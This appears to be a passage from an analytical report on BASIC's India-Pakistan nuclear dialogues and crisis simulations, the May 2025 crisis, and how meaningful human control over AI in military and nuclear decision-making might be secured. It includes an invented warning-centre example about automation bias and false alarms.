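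Wheeler and colleagues' main idea from this is the "escalation cascade". Each team escalated on purpose to look strong and also crossed lines it hadn't recognised, and the two effects reinforced each other. They also found that playing the rival country did not make players more sympathetic to it. Instead, players acted out their worst assumptions about it. This result is awkward for the Nuclear Responsibilities Approach, which relies on people's ability to see themselves through an adversary's eyes, although one day of role-play is a much weaker test than years of dialogue.

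The day after each simulation, players reviewed their choices and discussed in mixed groups what might have helped. They recommended training in how to explain one's own motives and acknowledge the other side's fears during a crisis, new hotlines between leaders and between military services, and joint study of past crises. They also wanted a ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command, advance notice of more kinds of missile tests, and more contact between younger experts. AI appears mainly in a proposed code of conduct for the media, under which neither side would spread deepfakes.

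The design of the simulations limits what we can learn from them about AI. BASIC excluded accidents, so an early-warning system could not produce a false alarm, which is among the most serious ways AI could fail. BASIC also started the game with an airstrike and added public pressure for retaliation, so the teams' escalation isn't surprising. According to BASIC (2026), the discussion at the report's launch also covered whether players would be as tough in a real crisis, with their careers and lives at risk.

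### The real crisis of May 2025

A real crisis began on 22 April 2025, a month after BASIC published its report on the two dialogues, when attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets across the border. Missile and drone attacks followed until a ceasefire on 10 May. McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from both countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a companion study to the simulations.

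Some of what they described is much like the Bahrain simulations. Indians dated the start of the crisis to the Pahalgam attack and saw India's strikes as justified retaliation, while Pakistanis dated it to the strikes. McClafferty concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate, and that both sides took greater risks with conventional weapons because they believed they could keep the fighting below the nuclear level. Sources outside BASIC support parts of this account. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* lists airstrikes, drones, cyber attacks and naval manoeuvres, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* describes two governments that tried to calibrate their actions but sometimes surprised each other.

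In the real crisis, however, the Stimson Center found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises, whereas Purple moved nuclear weapons forward within two or three rounds. American diplomacy also helped end the real crisis, while BASIC had deliberately kept the United States out of the simulated one. The simulations may therefore show how a crisis could develop if nobody intervened, but they probably exaggerate how quickly India and Pakistan would make nuclear threats.

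AI was more visible in the real crisis than in the simulated ones. Wheeler and colleagues mention deepfakes of Indian and Pakistani officials, and say misinformation made the crisis harder to navigate. This supports the survey's concern about information warfare, but they don't identify any military decision that a deepfake changed. McClafferty's study of the real crisis is also not a fully independent check on the simulations, because McClafferty co-wrote the report on them, and Wheeler, that report's lead author, advised on the study.

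### What private talks can add

Opinions from a few dozen invited people can show how those close to nuclear policy react to each other, which is difficult to learn in any other way, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. In Manama, one participant said their country's work on quantum computing was no threat because it was only for defence against cyber attacks. A participant from the other side answered that the same technology would make cyber attacks more powerful. The survey had found quantum technology to be the most reassuring of the eleven technologies, and this exchange gave a reason to doubt that.

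BASIC learned more from the simulations because it had observers in both teams. They could record that Yellow chose the air base in a rush and that Purple took the strike for a planned attack on its nuclear forces. After a real crisis, historians might wait decades for such evidence from both governments, if they ever got it. But readers have to rely on BASIC's own account of the simulations, as they do with its other unofficial talks.

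### Has the approach influenced governments?

BASIC has access to people with experience of government. Serving officials attended the Manama meeting. The four participants who wrote up the Istanbul proposals included Adil Sultan, who had spent more than 14 years in the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Hina Pandey, who had been a consultant to the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry. Britain has also paid for several rounds of this work. But all of this evidence comes from BASIC or its funder, and having access doesn't show that BASIC has influenced governments.

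There is little sign that India or Pakistan has adopted the proposals. In 2023 and again in 2026, BASIC recommended advance notice of hypersonic and cruise missile tests. Several of its reports have also proposed a ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command. Wheeler and colleagues say this repetition validates the earlier findings, but it also suggests that neither government has acted on them. Officials may have taken ideas home, but the confidentiality of the talks would hide that. Under the 1988 agreement, which still works in its original form, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since the early 1990s, although participants in Bahrain said the lists leave out newer sites.

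## What does BASIC say about human control when militaries use AI?

In a 2026 BASIC report, researchers argue that a person who approves a machine's output may still not control the decision. BASIC had just widened its Nuclear Responsibilities Programme to include AI. The report covers military decisions in general, and its public summary does not mention nuclear weapons. Three American organisations looked at the nuclear side in 2025, and their findings mostly support the same worry.

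### Why BASIC widened its nuclear programme

In early 2026 BASIC's Nuclear Responsibilities Programme became the Responsibilities and Global Governance Programme. According to *Nuclear Responsibilities Programme Renames to the Responsibilities and Global Governance Programme*, nuclear risks no longer develop separately from those in cyber, space and AI, so one programme should look at them together. The cyber attacks in the Bahrain simulations are a good example of this overlap.

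The programme still asks states to discuss their responsibilities. BASIC sees these as political tools rather than legal rules, and thinks they can guide behaviour where laws are missing or out of date. That is roughly the situation with military AI. But a government can accept a responsibility in a private meeting and later ignore it with few consequences.

BASIC's *Programme on Responsibilities and Global Governance* lists four areas of work: nuclear weapons, new technologies, outer space and the sea. South Asia remains a priority. BASIC is also adding staff who know about AI and space. It probably needed to, because the programme's reputation comes from nearly a decade of nuclear dialogue.

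BASIC's project on the responsible military use of AI was the first big example of the change. Funded by the Government of Canada, it set out to compare how Canada and its partners handle human-machine interaction, meaning how people supervise, understand and act on what a machine produces. BASIC planned to identify good practice and gaps in the rules, and to recommend improvements. It was most concerned about decisions made quickly and under great uncertainty, when people and machines can make each other's errors worse and it may be unclear afterwards who was responsible.

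### What the 2026 report argues

*Governing Military AI: Designing Meaningful Human Control in AI-Enabled Decision-Making* is probably the result of this project. BASIC lists it under *Publications* on its website, without authors or an exact date.

In its two-sentence public summary of the report, BASIC asks whether being "looped in" is enough for a person to exercise proper judgement and control. The report draws on 32 semi-structured interviews (in which the researcher has set questions but can follow up on interesting answers) with stakeholders in 14 countries, and it favours a "context-sensitive and risk-proportionate approach" to human-machine interaction. The summary doesn't identify the interviewees or list any recommendations. With an average of just over two interviews per country, the study could show different ways of thinking about control, but it couldn't establish how any one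 country's military behaves.

A person is "in the loop" if a system cannot act until that person approves, even if they approve everything without reading it. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard. It requires a person to have enough understanding, time and authority to judge what a military system does and to change it. Campaigners have long used the phrase about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are now bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

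If human control should suit the context and be proportionate to the risk, different uses of AI need different amounts of it. A program that predicts when a truck needs a new part can run with an occasional check, because a mistake affects only one repair. A program that proposes targets needs someone who can examine the evidence and reject the target. The setting matters too. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs is fairly safe if an analyst has a day to check its results, and much less safe if a commander has to act on them within minutes.

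This is sensible, but someone has to rate the risk in advance, and an armed force that wants a new tool quickly has a reason to rate its risk low. A mistake involving nuclear weapons could also do so much harm that even a very small chance of one would justify the strictest control.

### An invented example: four minutes to judge a warning

The following example is an illustration and does not come from BASIC's report.

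An officer in a warning centre has four minutes to tell superiors whether an attack has begun. Software that combines satellite and radar data shows a handful of incoming missiles with "high confidence", but it doesn't show which sensors detected them or why it ruled out other explanations. Checking the raw data would take fifteen minutes.

The software has been right in every exercise the officer can remember. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. They will follow a machine's instructions even when they can see obvious reasons not to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a record of a roundtable of 30 officials and experts, refers to considerable research on this. The officer also knows that dismissing a real attack would be a terrible mistake,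 and that they alone would have to answer for it, so they confirm the warning.

The country's leader then hears that the system detected an attack and that an officer confirmed it. The officer had no way to check the detection, so the confirmation adds no evidence, but it makes a possible error look more reliable.

Even a very accurate system would not solve this, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that in a period of tension a real attack happens on one day in 10,000 and the software gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 such days, there would be one real attack and about ten false alarms. Even if the software never missed an attack, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

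A second warning system would help a lot if it were independent of the first. With the same error rate, both systems would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, so if both reported an attack, the attack would be about 99% likely to be real. But if the same software interprets the data from both, a single fault can cause false alarms in both at once, so the second report adds little. An officer who sees only one combined score can't tell whether the two reports are independent.

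The officer therefore needs to see what each sensor reported and know which sensors could fail for the same reason. Training exercises in which the software is wrong would also help, by giving the officer practice in overruling it. The officer must also be free to answer "I can't tell", and that answer must reach the leader.

Human judgement is most useful when it draws on information the machine doesn't have. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted his satellite alarm partly because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. But officers can also trust a machine too little. Sceptical people may ignore good analysis, as Anthony Aguirre pointed out in a paper for the American roundtable. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which funded the roundtable.

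Even a well-trained officer may not be able to judge a warning in four minutes. The best safeguard may then be unrelated to AI, such as a hidden submarine that lets the leader wait.

### What AI already does in nuclear command

Nuclear command systems already use some AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for an April 2025 workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe this AI as narrow, meaning that each program does one kind of task. Early-warning programs, for example, follow written rules to identify a missile launch and its path, then pass the result to people for checking.

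The primer also describes Pathfinder, which the North American air defence command uses to combine data from more than 300 sensors. The data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody saw it all together. Pathfinder helps operators assess threats faster, but combining the data could create the problem in the example above unless operators can still see each sensor's readings.

Nuclear planners have traditionally preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and predict. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test. Mishra and Reiner classify expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement, as deterministic, but they also write that such systems improve with experience. Both claims can't be fully true, because a program that keeps learning may later give a different output for the same input.

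The American military has become more open about wanting AI. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 US review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. By 2025 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, wanted AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

### Where the risks and benefits might be

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought AI carried little risk in maintenance and logistics. They were more worried about war planning, targeting and advice to leaders, particularly software that predicts what an adversary will do. Such software has little reliable data to train on, and in a crisis there is little time to check its predictions.

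They also counted early warning as a low-stakes use, at least with older kinds of AI. This is hard to reconcile with their view that AI is more dangerous when people have no time to check it, because a missile warning is perhaps the clearest example of having so little time. They may have meant that older programs are simple and well understood, but the Soviet system that raised the false alarm in 1983 was also much simpler than today's AI.

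The participants disagreed about whether AI would give leaders more time. Faster analysis could leave more time to think, but it could encourage leaders to decide sooner, and if both sides speed up, the conflict moves faster. Governments can gain time in other ways, such as by changing their plans for when to use nuclear weapons, and the participants knew of no American method for comparing these with AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommended developing one. It also wanted clear measures for judging each proposed use of AI, and a rule that keeps AI away from the most sensitive functions, such as the authority to launch. A "risk-proportionate" policy would need this kind of detail to be useful.

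The Nuclear Threat Initiative, another American organisation, looked beyond the command system. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts. They started from the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because new technology can corrupt the information that the human relies on. Several interviewees feared that a president could make "good decisions based on bad information".

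This could happen without any attack. One interviewee suggested that an AI-written briefing could be so detailed and polished that a president assumes experienced staff have thought it through. An adversary could also fake the voice of a trusted adviser, or use data from phones and social media to find the people who run nuclear forces and then deceive or distract them. Better displays in a warning centre would do little to prevent this.

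Shaw and colleagues also list benefits, including greater confidence in warnings, nuclear forces that are harder to disable, and new help for arms control. More reliable warnings could give leaders grounds to dismiss a false alarm. More sensors and better software can provide this, as long as they don't all share the same weakness.

The study reports a range of opinions rather than a consensus, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. Workshops and interviews also can't establish how often an officer would accept a false warning. That would require experiments in which trained officers use realistic systems under time pressure. The American studies are mainly about the United States, while BASIC's interviews covered 14 countries.

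### Promises to keep humans in control

By mid-2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists, four of the five main nuclear-armed states had made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France did so together in 2022, and China did so in a statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in November 2024. Russia, the fifth state, had not. The count does not include India and Pakistan.

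The United States has gone somewhat further. Its defence act for 2025 states that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear orders. Mishra and Reiner record that Strategic Command promised in the same year to keep a person in the loop wherever an action is essential to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the advice and warnings a president receives before deciding. But the promise doesn't specify what the human in the loop must be able to understand or change.

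International discussions have dealt with military AI as a whole. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports on five regional consultations held in 2025. Informal exchanges followed at the UN in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the recent UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI. Informal exchanges can lead to commitments, but they aren't binding.

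Critics have a good case that the existing pledges are too vague. Participants in the American roundtable found no agreed understanding of what human control means in practice. The officer in the example above would satisfy most versions of the pledge, and so would a government that uses software to classify signals as threats, list the options and set the pace, as long as a person gives the final order. Rivals also can't see inside each other's command systems, and may assume the other side has connected its warning system directly to its missiles.

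The pledges would still make it harder for a government to hand part of nuclear decision-making to automated systems, as some American analysts have advocated. The pledges' vague wording may also be why China and the United States could agree on it.

But humans are more likely to be misled than to be left out of the decision, so a pledge that addressed this would be more useful. Governments could promise, for example, to present a warning to leaders as confirmed only if two independent systems support it, and to let the people who check it see the underlying data. Rivals would struggle to verify this, but they could ask each other how it works. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that nuclear powers start in a similar way, by agreeing on what their terms mean.
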